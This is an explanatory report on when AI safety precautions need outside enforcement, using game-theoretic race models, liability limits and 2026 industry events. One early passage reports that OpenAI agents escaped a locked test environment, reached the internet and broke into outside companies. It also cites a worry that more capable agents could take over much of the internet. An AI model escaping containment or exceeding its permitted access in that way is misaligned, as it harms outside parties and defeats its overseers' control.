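# When AI Safety Precautions Need Outside Enforcement and When Voluntary Cooperation Is Enough

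## What a safety precaution costs a developer and what it saves everyone else

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, often called frontier developers, can take precautions that make a serious accident less likely. These precautions cost money and slow development, and a company that takes them may fall behind a rival that does not. Economists and AI researchers have asked how much care developers take voluntarily, when this differs from what would be best for everyone affected, and what an outside authority would have to do to close the gap. The answers depend heavily on how likely an accident is and who would bear the damage.

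### Precautions and accidents

A precaution is a step that lowers the chance of an accident and requires the developer to spend money, time or both. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a paper from OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe several: testing a system's safety and security during development, assessing its effects on society before release, delaying release until the evidence shows tolerable risk, and abandoning a project that cannot meet that standard. Developers in 2026 would add securing a model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy to steal the model) and having outsiders evaluate the model. Under a plan that ABC News describes in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), independent evaluators would get offices, access badges and laptops inside the companies they check.

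The clearest current example of a precaution is a delay. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted the time for security and for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that it also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that push capabilities forward to safety projects. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors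 did not think the delay ruinous, but one day's trading in a company that had listed eleven days earlier is weak evidence.

Lost time is often the largest cost of a safety precaution, but Askell and colleagues point to others as well. Testing and research take staff and money. A safer product may perform worse, as when a self-driving car's speed is capped. A careful company will also choose not to build some lucrative products. How much lost time matters depends on whether the first company to finish gains a lasting advantage, and they acknowledge that it may not. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many markets they have done better than the pioneer. Where being first brings no lasting advantage, a developer has less reason to cut corners.

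The nearest current example of an accident did little damage and hurt nobody. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could, within six to twelve months, take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a worry rather than an estimate of probability, but it gives a fair idea of what "catastrophic accident" means in this debate: damage on that scale or larger, most of it to people with no stake in the company.

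### One developer's choice

Leave rivals aside for now. A precaution costs a developer c and lowers the accident probability by d. If an accident happens, the developer itself loses L, and people outside the company lose H, the outside harm. A developer that looks only at its own accounts takes the precaution when

d × L > c

and society as a whole is better off with the precaution when

d × (L + H) > c.

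Suppose a precaution costs $100 million, and an accident would cost the developer $20 billion and everyone else $2 trillion. The developer will take the precaution voluntarily if it cuts the probability of an accident by more than 0.5 percentage points ($100 million divided by $20 billion). Society as a whole benefits if the precaution cuts that probability by more than about 0.005 percentage points, or one chance in 20,000 ($100 million divided by the total loss of $2.02 trillion), a threshold about a hundred times lower than the developer's.

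Enforcement matters when a precaution cuts the accident probability by between 0.005 and 0.5 percentage points. Suppose a round of testing costs $100 million and cuts the probability by 0.1 percentage points. It saves the developer $20 million in expected losses, so a developer that cares only about profit skips it, even though it would save everyone together about $2 billion. An outside authority could change that decision by making the developer expect to lose at least $80 million more from skipping the testing. Enforcement is unnecessary above 0.5 percentage points because the developer would test anyway, and below 0.005 points it would require a precaution that costs more than it saves.

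The gap comes from H, and most industries have some version of it. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 Volkswagen recall over a possible brake fault. The driver bought the car, but the defect could have injured a pedestrian. Catastrophic risk is unusual because of the limit on L. A company cannot lose more than it has, so beyond a certain point a worse accident costs it nothing extra. If the outside harm in the example were $20 trillion instead of $2 trillion, society's threshold would fall to about 0.0005%, while the developer's would stay at 0.5%.

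Customers who avoid dangerous products, courts that award damages and regulators that impose fines can all raise a developer's own stake in safety. Askell and colleagues argued that all three work less well for AI than for established industries such as pharmaceuticals. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and the developer may not know either. Some harms spread so widely that no court could attribute them to one company. They wrote in 2019, when hardly any law dealt with AI specifically, but there is still a limit to what a company can pay in damages or fines.

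Developers are also run by people, who may care what happens to others. If the developer in the example gave a dollar of outside harm just 1% of the weight of a dollar of its own losses, its effective loss would double to $40 billion and its threshold would drop from 0.5% to 0.25%, which is still fifty times society's threshold. Most of the formal work assumes that developers are purely self-interested, which is best read as a pessimistic case.

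### Promises and enforcement

A voluntary commitment is a promise to take precautions that no court or regulator can enforce. Enforcement means inspection backed by a penalty, liability for damage, or a prohibition, none of which the developer can waive. Anthropic's delay is voluntary because the company chose it and could end it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after an earlier slowdown that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

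A promise can still have some effect. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top", in which a company's good practice helps it to recruit and its rivals then copy the practice. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. In the example, the recruiting benefit lowers c by offsetting part of the precaution's cost. Amodei does not think this is enough, since the same essay proposes legislation with required risk assessments and outside testing. He also asks for regulation on top of existing liability, rather than relying on lawsuits alone, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

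In practice, voluntary cooperation and outside enforcement can overlap. The American nuclear industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and the chemical industry set up a programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that the nuclear body has the better reputation, and suggest that this may be because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions. Laws may require little that is new. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares AI rules up to June 2026. It finds that the American state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did, while stricter bills failed. Such a law can stop developers from dropping precautions they already take, but it does much less about precautions in the gap between the two thresholds, because developers are not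 taking those.

### Adding a rival

When there are two developers, the value of one's precaution depends on what the other does. In game theory, the study of such situations, a developer's payoff is the result it gets from a given pair of choices. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own choice, though the outcome may not be good for anyone.

Suppose two equally able developers race for a prize worth $100 billion. If both take precautions, or both skip them, each has an even chance of winning. If only one skips them, that developer is certain to win. A winner that skipped precautions has an accident with probability p, and the accident wipes out the prize. For simplicity, the example ignores the cost of the precautions and the harm to outsiders. The table gives the first developer's expected payoff in billions of dollars.

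| Choices | p = 20% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 50 | 50 |
| First skips, rival takes care | 80 | 40 |
| First takes care, rival skips | 0 | 0 |
| Both skip | 40 | 20 |

At an accident probability of 20%, a developer expects to earn more by skipping the precaution, whatever its rival does. It expects $80 billion instead of $50 billion against a careful rival, and $40 billion instead of nothing against a careless one. The same is true for the rival, so both skip and each expects $40 billion, although each would have expected $50 billion if both had taken care. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the only equilibrium is for both to skip. An unenforced promise to take care does not help, because each developer gains by breaking it.

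At 60%, a developer that can count on its rival to take the precaution does better to take it too, which brings $50 billion rather than the $40 billion from skipping it. If the rival skips the precaution, the developer still does better to skip it as well. The race now has two equilibria, one in which both developers take the precaution and one in which neither does. Game theorists call this a coordination game, specifically a "stag hunt".

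Askell and colleagues write the general condition that a developer takes care if its expected payoff from doing so is higher than its expected payoff from skipping the precaution, given the chance q it assigns to its rival taking care. In the 60% column, care brings 50q and skipping brings 40q + 20(1 − q), so care is better once q exceeds two thirds. In the 20% column, care is never better, even if the developer is certain its rival will take care.

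They derive five factors that favour cooperation from the same condition: more trust, a larger gain when both developers take care, a smaller loss for a developer that takes care alone, a smaller reward for exploiting a careful rival, and a worse result when both skip precautions. Trust is the chance q, and each of the other four changes the payoff in one row of the table. If customers paid enough extra for safety that a developer taking care alone still made $10 billion, the trust needed in the 60% column would fall from two thirds to one half. Penalties lower the payoffs in the rows where the developer skips precautions. In the 20% column, an expected penalty of more than $30 billion turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, and one of more than $40 billion makes taking care the better choice whatever the rival does.

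In *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies said that competitive pressure kept any single company from slowing down alone. Axios cited the petition when it called the position of the leading companies "the classic prisoner's dilemma". But the employees' statement is just as consistent with a coordination game, because a developer that takes care alone gets nothing in either column of this table. The two games differ in whether a company would still cut corners if it were sure that its rivals would not, and the statement does not settle that.

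Real developers also interact repeatedly, which a single table leaves out. Askell and colleagues note that the threat of later retaliation can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma behave more like a stag hunt. But they caution that if AI advances so fast that one lead decides the outcome, the race looks more like a single round, and the threat loses its force.

Cooperation between competitors can harm the public. Companies in a price war would all be better off if they agreed to keep prices up, but their customers would pay more. Antitrust law exists partly to preserve this kind of competition. Cooperation on safety is different because a careless race harms the public as well as the companies, and developers that agree on a level of care can still compete on everything else.

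### How the question developed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can skimp on safety to improve their chance of finishing first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) examined what would sustain cooperation, but left open whether AI development would produce this kind of collective problem. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who imitate whichever rivals do best. In that model, private and collective interests conflict only in a middle range of risk, and a rule imposed outside that range could be useless or even harmful.

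The argument became practical in 2026, when the heads of several leading companies said that development should slow down. Much of the dispute since then has been about who should slow it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should police itself when the company proposing the plan was winning the race. Other critics, cited in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), warned that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of established companies. Fudenberg and Koh themselves asked when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government involvement. In their model, the companies slow down if the risk of disaster is high enough, may either race or hold back if it is middling, and race if it is low.

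## How accident risk and speed divide a two-team race into three zones

In the $100 billion race, finishing early had no value of its own. Han and colleagues add that value in their model of developers that imitate successful rivals. In a short race between two equal teams, the outcome depends almost entirely on the accident probability, p, and the speed advantage, s, which is how many times faster a team moves when it skips precautions.

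### The rules of the race

Two teams race towards a goal W steps away. In every round, each team either takes precautions or skips them. Taking precautions slightly reduces a team's payoff and moves it one step, while skipping them moves it s steps without that reduction. If s = 1.5 and the goal is 100 steps away, a team that always takes precautions needs 100 rounds, and a team that always skips them needs about 67.

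The first team to finish wins the prize, B, and teams that finish together split it. The teams also share some income each round in proportion to their speed, much as companies earn money from products they sell along the way. A race is short if the prize divided by the number of rounds is much larger than this income. In the short race that Han and colleagues plot, the prize comes to 100 per round, the income is 4 and precautions cost 1. Long races, in which the income matters more than the prize, work differently.

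An accident wipes out everything the unsafe team has earned. The probability of an accident rises in proportion to the share of rounds in which the team skipped precautions, from zero if it never skipped them to p if it always did.

Each team follows one of three strategies. It can always take precautions, never take them, or be "conditionally safe", which means taking them in the first round and then copying its rival's previous move. Game theorists call this last strategy tit-for-tat. It has done well in repeated prisoner's dilemmas because a team that cheats in one round suffers for it in the next.

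In a short race, a conditional team retaliates too late. By the time it sees its rival cutting corners, the rival is half a step ahead. Both teams then run at the same speed, so the gap never closes and the conditional team loses the prize, just as an always-safe team would. Askell and colleagues warned of this case, in which a single lead decides the outcome. Because the two careful strategies have almost the same results in a short race, it is enough to compare careful teams with unsafe ones.

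### What each team earns

Let the prize be worth 1 per round of a safe race, and ignore the income and the cost of precautions. Take s = 1.5 and p = 0.6.

Two careful teams finish together and get 0.5 each. If an unsafe team faces a careful one, the unsafe team wins the whole prize in two thirds of the time, which is worth 1.5 per round. It has only a 40% chance of avoiding an accident, so its expected payoff is 0.6, while the careful team gets nothing. Two unsafe teams split the same early prize and expect 0.3 each.

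The table gives one team's expected payoff per round for several accident probabilities, still with s = 1.5.

| Choices | Formula | p = 0.2 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe, rival careful | s(1 − p) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Both unsafe | s(1 − p)/2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| Careful, rival unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

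In the $100 billion race, a developer facing a careful rival at an accident probability of 60% did better by taking care too. In Han and colleagues' model, a developer in the same position does better by skipping precautions (0.6 against 0.5). The results differ because Han and colleagues score the prize per round, so a team that finishes sooner earns more, whereas the $100 billion example counted the prize once.

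### When care is better for both teams

Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the teams' average payoff. Two careful teams do better than two unsafe ones when

1/2 > s(1 − p)/2, which means p > 1 − 1/s.

The welfare boundary is the accident risk, p, above which both teams do better if they both take precautions than if they both skip them. For a speed of s = 1.5, it lies at p = 0.33. At p = 0.6, each team would get 0.5 if both took precautions and 0.3 if both skipped them. At p = 0.2, each would still get 0.5 with precautions but 0.6 without them.

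### Which behaviour spreads

The teams in the model do not work out their best reply to a rival. Han and colleagues imagine a population of 100 teams that race each other in pairs and compare results. When a team with payoff f compares itself with a team whose payoff is g, it copies that team's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(g − f))),

where β is the strength of imitation. Equal payoffs make copying a coin toss, and the larger the gap, the more reliably the better strategy wins out.

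Suppose p = 0.6 and half the population is careful. A careful team averages 0.25, because it gets 0.5 against careful rivals and nothing against unsafe ones. An unsafe team averages 0.45. On the model's scale, where the prize is 100 per round, these payoffs are 25 and 45. With β = 0.1, a careful team that compares itself with an unsafe one copies it 88% of the time, while an unsafe team copies a careful one 12% of the time. Precautions die out, although every team would earn more if all of them took precautions.

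Now and then a team tries another strategy at random. If this happens rarely, the population is nearly always uniform, and what matters is how easily a single newcomer can convert it. One strategy is "risk-dominant" over another if a lone team using it is more likely to take over a population of the other kind than the reverse. In a large population this comes down to a simple test: the risk-dominant strategy is the one that earns more against a rival equally likely to be of either kind. Care passes this test when

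1/2 + 0 > s(1 − p) + s(1 − p)/2, which means p > 1 − 1/(3s).

This is the selection boundary, which lies at 0.78 for s = 1.5. It is much higher than the welfare boundary because the test includes mixed races, in which the careful team gets nothing and the unsafe team takes the whole prize.

The two boundaries create three zones. The compliance zone is above 0.78, where taking precautions is better for both teams and also spreads. The dilemma zone is between 0.33 and 0.78, where taking precautions is better for both teams but skipping them spreads. The innovation zone is below 0.33, where skipping precautions is better for both teams and also spreads. In Han and colleagues' calculations for s = 1.5, unsafe teams dominate the population at p = 0.6, and the two careful strategies dominate it at p = 0.9.

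### Where assurance could do the work of a penalty

Risk-dominance shows which behaviour is likely to spread through a population, but it leaves open whether two particular developers could hold to an agreement. The same payoffs answer that too. A team with a careful rival gets 1/2 from care and s(1 − p) from skipping precautions, so it gains by cheating whenever

p < 1 − 1/(2s).

For s = 1.5, this line is at 0.67. A team whose rival is unsafe always does better by being unsafe too, because taking precautions gains it nothing.

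When p is between 0.33 and 0.67, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and a team does better by cheating even if it is certain that its rival will be careful. At p = 0.6, for example, the team gets 0.6 by cheating and 0.5 by keeping its word, so the payoffs have to change before both teams have reason to be careful.

When the accident probability p is above 0.67, the race is a coordination game, and a team will take care voluntarily if it is confident enough that its rival will too. The confidence it needs falls as p rises, from at least 82% at p = 0.7 to 50% at 0.78 and 18% at 0.9. The selection boundary lies at 0.78 because the required confidence there is 50%. Between 0.67 and 0.78, imitation leads a population away from care, but two developers that could check on each other might sustain it without fines, and inspectors who only reported what they saw could be enough for this.

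That strip, where assurance alone can work, is always a quarter of the dilemma zone, whatever the speed advantage. In the other three quarters, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If the accident probability were equally likely to fall anywhere in the dilemma zone, which there is no reason to assume, there would be a 75% chance that assurance alone would fail. Developers in this zone can rely on mutual trust only if the accident risk is rather high.

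With these payoffs, the same race can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt (a coordination game), depending on p and s. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on game-theoretic scenarios, instead classifies by activity, with capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

The boundary also depends on how the prize is scored. In the $100 billion race, which counted the prize once, the game changed at an accident probability of 50%. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also counts the prize once, in a shorter race designed for human players. If each player in that race must choose between always taking care and never taking care, mutual carelessness is the only equilibrium at accident probabilities below 0.515. Mutual carelessness and mutual care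 are both equilibria between 0.515 and 0.921, and only mutual care is an equilibrium above 0.921.

The boundaries move with the speed advantage as well.

| Speed advantage s | Care is better for both teams above | Coordination game above | Care spreads above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

With the accident probability fixed at 0.8, the outcome depends on how much speed a team gains by skipping precautions. If skipping them makes a team 1.5 times as fast, safe behavior spreads without outside help. If it doubles the team's speed, safe behavior no longer spreads, though teams that trusted each other could still keep taking precautions. If it triples the team's speed, the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

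The row for s = 1.1 is perhaps the most surprising. A speed advantage of only 10% creates a dilemma zone from 0.09 to 0.70, because the winner takes everything, however small its lead. Precautions can therefore be very hard to keep up even when they slow a team only slightly.

### What a rule achieves in each zone

The case for a rule that makes both teams take precautions is strongest in the dilemma zone. At p = 0.6, the rule raises each team's payoff from 0.3 to 0.5. Because both teams gain, they might well ask for the rule while continuing to cut corners until it takes effect.

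A large enough penalty can have the same effect. Suppose an unsafe team expects to pay a fixed amount per round, measured on the scale where the prize is worth 1. At p = 0.6, a penalty above 0.1 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Above 0.2, care becomes risk-dominant and spreads by imitation. Above 0.3, care is the better choice whatever the rival does. A regulator that can also give each team good information about the other may need only the smallest of these penalties.

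A penalty that leaves the prize untouched has very little effect. The model already includes a mild form of regulation, in which an unsafe team may be found out and lose that round's income. With the values that Han and colleagues use, even perfect detection lowers the selection boundary only from about 0.775 to 0.76, because the team loses its share of an income of 4 per round while racing for a prize worth 150 per round. A fine would also have little effect if it were large next to a company's current sales but small next to what the company hopes to win.

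Rivals might also discipline each other. A follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), models a careful team that can slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by refusing to collaborate with it or reporting it to the authorities, but also slows itself by doing so. If the sanction is strong enough to stop both teams completely, careful teams that use it become risk-dominant over unsafe ones throughout the dilemma zone. This is because an unsafe team no longer wins against a careful one, which leaves only the comparison between mutual care and mutual carelessness. The remedy is extreme because the careful team must be willing to stop its own work too.

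In the compliance zone, a rule changes little because precautions spread without one. But mutual carelessness is still an equilibrium. At p = 0.9, a team with an unsafe rival expects 0.075 from skipping precautions and nothing from taking them, so if both teams start out unsafe, neither gains by switching alone. In a population, taking precautions becomes the better choice once about 18% of teams do so. Temporary pressure could raise the share to that level, and Han and colleagues allow that encouragement may help while teams are still experimenting.

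In the innovation zone, requiring precautions lowers welfare as the model measures it. At p = 0.2, the requirement cuts each team's payoff from 0.6 to 0.5, and the loss grows as the risk falls or the speed advantage rises. Punishing every unsafe team has this drawback, according to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a summary of this line of research. Punishing only teams that had voluntarily promised to take precautions still reduced unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone and avoided the harm in the innovation zone, presumably because teams do not make the promise where nobody gains from keeping it.

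A short race needs regulation only if its risk, p, falls in the middle range, so a regulator who knows that a race is short but does not know p cannot tell whether a rule would help. Members of the research team left out this part of their result in an article for a general audience in The Conversation, where they called short races "sprints" and said that those due to finish soonest would be the most important to regulate.

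### How well the boundaries hold up

The boundaries come from simplified payoffs that omit the income, the cost of precautions and the chance of being found out. Including all three, with a 50% chance of being found out, leaves the welfare boundary at 0.33 and lowers the selection boundary only from 0.78 to 0.77.

Han and colleagues found that the boundaries between the zones stayed the same when they varied the strength of imitation a hundredfold. The boundaries also held when an accident also destroyed some or all of the careful rival's earnings, because in a short race a careful team that meets an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left to lose. This second test covers only harm to the other racer. With more than two teams, the welfare boundary stays where it is, but the dilemma zone expands into the compliance zone.

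Another assumption is that any team may race against and copy any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places teams on networks where they race against and copy only their neighbours. On a regular grid, the zones hardly changed. On networks where a few teams had very many contacts, unsafe development became less common and the dilemma zone shrank, though it did not vanish. This improvement largely disappeared when each team's payoff was divided by its number of contacts, which suggests that other teams had copied well-connected careful teams because their earnings added up over many races. Most of these simulations had about a thousand teams, so the results may not apply well to a race between a handful of companies.

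A more serious problem is that the model includes so few strategies. Fernández Domingos and Han added one that skips precautions in the first round and then copies its rival. It gains half a step on an always-safe team, then returns to careful work and wins with almost no risk. With this strategy available, "always safe" is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels they studied (10%, 60% and 90%). At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both teams to be conditionally safe, so both still take precautions as long as neither starts skipping them. At 10% and 60%, every equilibrium leads to unsafe development throughout the race.

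The same trick would work in the hundred-round race. With p = 0.9, a team that skips precautions in a single round has an accident probability of 0.9%. If half a step is enough to win, as it is when an unsafe team meets a conditional one, the team almost doubles its expected prize. So even a very high p does not make unconditional care stable, because p is the risk of skipping precautions in every round, and a team may need to skip them in only one. Occasional lapses therefore matter as much to a regulator as constant neglect, and they are probably harder to detect.

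### What the model leaves out

Han and colleagues changed the wording of their title from a "race for AI supremacy" in the draft to "an idealised AI race" in the published version. The new wording is fairer because several of the idealisations affect where the boundaries between the zones lie.

The teams are equally able, and two careful teams always tie. Suppose instead that one is naturally 20% faster and that s is still 1.5. The slower team gets nothing if it takes care, whatever the leader does. Its only chance is to skip precautions and hope that the leader doesn't, which is worth trying unless an accident is certain. The leader expects this, so it has to skip them too or lose. Under these rules, a small lead removes the compliance zone. But a leader more than 1.5 times as fast as its rival can take every precaution and still win.

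These results assume that the faster team always wins. If luck also affects who finishes first, a small lead or a single skipped precaution improves a team's odds only slightly, and teams can more easily stay careful. Real research involves plenty of luck, so the equal split between careful teams is best read as each having an even chance of winning.

In the model, teams gain speed only by cutting corners. Real developers also gain it by buying computer chips and hiring staff, and a careful company with more of both may outpace a careless one. The model also sets speed (s) and accident risk (p) separately. A real developer that cuts more corners would probably increase both, and it could choose how many to cut.

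The model assumes that careful work never leads to an accident, which overstates the value of precautions. If a team taking every precaution still had a 10% chance of an accident, then for s = 1.5 the welfare boundary would rise from 0.33 to 0.40 and the selection boundary from 0.78 to 0.80. Both boundaries rise because imperfect precautions are worth less to the teams and to anyone who wants to require them.

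Finally, the model's measure of welfare covers only the two teams and omits harm to anyone else. At s = 1.5 and p = 0.3, two unsafe teams expect 0.525 each, slightly more than the 0.5 they would each get by taking precautions. This puts the race in the innovation zone, where the model implies that the teams should be left alone. That calculation includes the 30% chance of disaster only as the loss of the teams' own winnings.

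## Losses that fall on people outside the race

Leaving those two teams alone gains them a combined total of only 0.05 per round. Harm to outsiders would outweigh that gain if an accident did them damage worth more than a ninth of the prize. For a prize of $100 billion, that threshold is about $11 billion, far less than the hundreds of billions in damage that Amodei worries about.

### Who bears the loss

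An accident can hurt the careless developer, its rivals and the public. The developer's own losses deter it directly. Its customers' losses also hurt it, because customers can leave. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that AI companies work hard to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, because reliable products sell. Competition gives companies little reason to work on preventing a rare catastrophe, because doing so wins few customers.

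People who aren't a developer's customers can't respond to harm by taking their business elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of sexual imagery made with AI without the victim's consent, where the victim suffers the psychological and social harm. It adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is delayed. A developer's own losses therefore depend on who is harmed and when, as well as on how much harm there is.

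### When rivals share the loss

In an appendix, Han and colleagues let a careless team's accident destroy a fraction γ of its careful rival's earnings. At γ = 0 only the careless team suffers, and at γ = 1 the rival loses everything too. Raising γ makes care slightly less attractive, because it hurts the careful team without adding to the careless team's loss. The effect is small in a short race. With the values they use, raising γ from 0 to 1 moves the selection boundary only from 0.768 to 0.774.

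In a long race, where income matters more than the prize, a careful team has more to lose. Suppose s = 1.5 and careless teams are never found out. With Han and colleagues' values, a careful team earns 1 per round against a careful rival and 0.6 against a careless one. A careless team that avoids an accident earns 2.4 against a careful rival and 2 against another careless one. Always-safe teams are risk-dominant above p = 0.64 if a rival's accident does not affect their earnings, but only above p = 0.74 if it wipes out those earnings. Sharing the loss therefore makes unsafe play more common.

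For conditionally safe teams, the boundary rises further, from 0.25 to 0.50. Han and colleagues count this as an improvement because, in this long race, two careless teams earn more than two careful ones until p reaches 0.50. But the size of the shift is doubtful. A conditional team that meets a careless rival skips precautions in every round after the first, yet the payoff they calculate for that team leaves out the risk that it causes an accident itself. With that risk included, the boundary is 0.50 even if nobody shares the loss.

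The appendix also assumes that when both teams are careless, one team's accident does not affect the other. If each team had an independent chance p of an accident, and either accident ruined both, the welfare boundary of the short race would fall from 0.33 to 0.18 and the selection boundary from 0.78 to 0.71. The dilemma zone would start at a lower risk and be somewhat wider.

So far an accident has destroyed only winnings. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds the cost of the catastrophe itself. Two rivals decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do all human cognitive work. It is worth V if it is safe, which has probability π, and deploying it costs I. If it is unsafe, each rival loses D. When the winner takes everything, the rival that deploys first expects

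πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the other expects −(1 − π)D. The catastrophe appears in both expressions, so it cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. The developer deploys as soon as πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose that deployment costs $10 billion and has an 80% chance of being safe, and that a catastrophe would cost each rival $1 trillion. A developer deploys once the system is worth $12.5 billion, although it expects to lose by deploying unless the system is worth at least $262.5 billion. Counting the other rival's loss raises that threshold to $512.5 billion, without including any harm to the public. Tan calls the range from $12.5 billion to $262.5 billion the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe would widen this range by raising the upper figure but not the lower one.

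The result depends on Tan's assumption that if a developer waits, its rival deploys with the same chance of disaster, so waiting protects nobody. If waiting made it more likely that neither deployed an unsafe system, D would matter again. Tan models a race already under way and contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which developers choose before the race begins and a large enough shared loss can sustain cooperation.

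Shared losses can also give rivals a reason to watch each other. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear companies realised that they were "hostages of each other", in a phrase Trout quotes, because the public judged them together. When the plant's owner sued the manufacturer and damaging details began to emerge, other plant owners pressed for a settlement. That protected the industry's reputation rather than anyone's safety, but the same worry about reputation led the companies to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Trout expects a comparable AI accident to hurt careful developers too. A careless developer would still have little reason to take precautions, since its competitors would bear most of the losses, but those competitors would have a reason to police it.

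### When the public bears the loss

Harm to the public is easy to add to Han and colleagues' payoffs. Let H be the outside harm, and suppose that a race between two careless teams ends in a public disaster with probability p. Score the harm as the model scores the prize, per round, so that both count for more when the race is shorter. On the scale of a safe race, two careless teams then produce a total of s(1 − p)B − spH, while two careful teams produce B. Skipping precautions is collectively better only when

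p < (1 − 1/s) / (1 + H/B).

If H is zero, this is the welfare boundary from before. The table shows how quickly it falls as the harm grows.

| Speed advantage s | H = 0 | H = 1 prize | H = 10 prizes | H = 100 prizes | Care spreads above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.007 | 0.89 |

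The last column does not depend on the outside harm, H, because the teams do not bear that harm. For s = 1.5, the dilemma zone takes up 57% of the range below 0.78 when there is no outside harm, 96% when the harm is ten times the prize, and more than 99% when it is a hundred times the prize.

In the enlarged zone, a rule requiring precautions still makes both developers better off when p is between 0.33 and 0.78. When p is between 0.03 and 0.33 and the harm is ten prizes, the same rule makes both of them worse off. At p = 0.2, it lowers the developers' combined payoff by 0.2 per round and spares the public an expected loss of 3. Trust and mutual inspection don't help in this lower range, because two selfish developers that could make a binding agreement would agree to skip precautions. They would take precautions only if an outside body enforced them or if they had some concern for the public.

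These numbers depend on how many disasters a race can cause. If each careless team could cause its own disaster, the boundary for a harm worth ten prizes would fall from 0.03 to about 0.016. The formula omits what the public gains from getting the technology sooner, and including that gain would raise the boundary. The formula also needs an estimate of H/B, which is largely a guess for a catastrophe that has never happened.

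### What a company can lose

A court could in principle make a developer pay for the harm it does to outsiders, but only up to what the developer owns. Lawyers call a person or company that cannot pay the full amount "judgment-proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) argued that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability.

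The limit affects both whether a company takes on a dangerous activity and how carefully it does so. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets considers building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cause billions in losses. It may build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on safety. In the model, an injurer liable for every accident takes no care if its assets are below a certain level. Above that level, care increases with assets. The problem is milder if an injurer that took proper care owes nothing, because care then removes the whole liability instead of only making an accident less likely.

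Trout used figures from 2025 to ask whether leading AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Several startups probably could not, and for OpenAI and Anthropic it might have depended on whether investors would put in more money. Both have grown so much since then that they could probably pay now. But a catastrophe could do far more than $20 billion of damage. A company worth $1 trillion that did $20 trillion of harm could pay for at most 5% of it.

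The risk that an accident destroys the company does not close this gap, because its owners can lose no more than their investment. A struggling company may have even less to lose from an accident if it expects to fail anyway unless it wins the race. Trout suggests that startups with heavy losses probably see falling behind their competitors as a more pressing threat to their survival than a rare accident.

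Trout still doubts that limited assets are the main problem, and thinks the race for market share matters more. Trout doesn't think Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. This is an intuition rather than evidence, but it fits the short race, where teams skip precautions at p = 0.6 even though they lose everything they have won if an accident happens.

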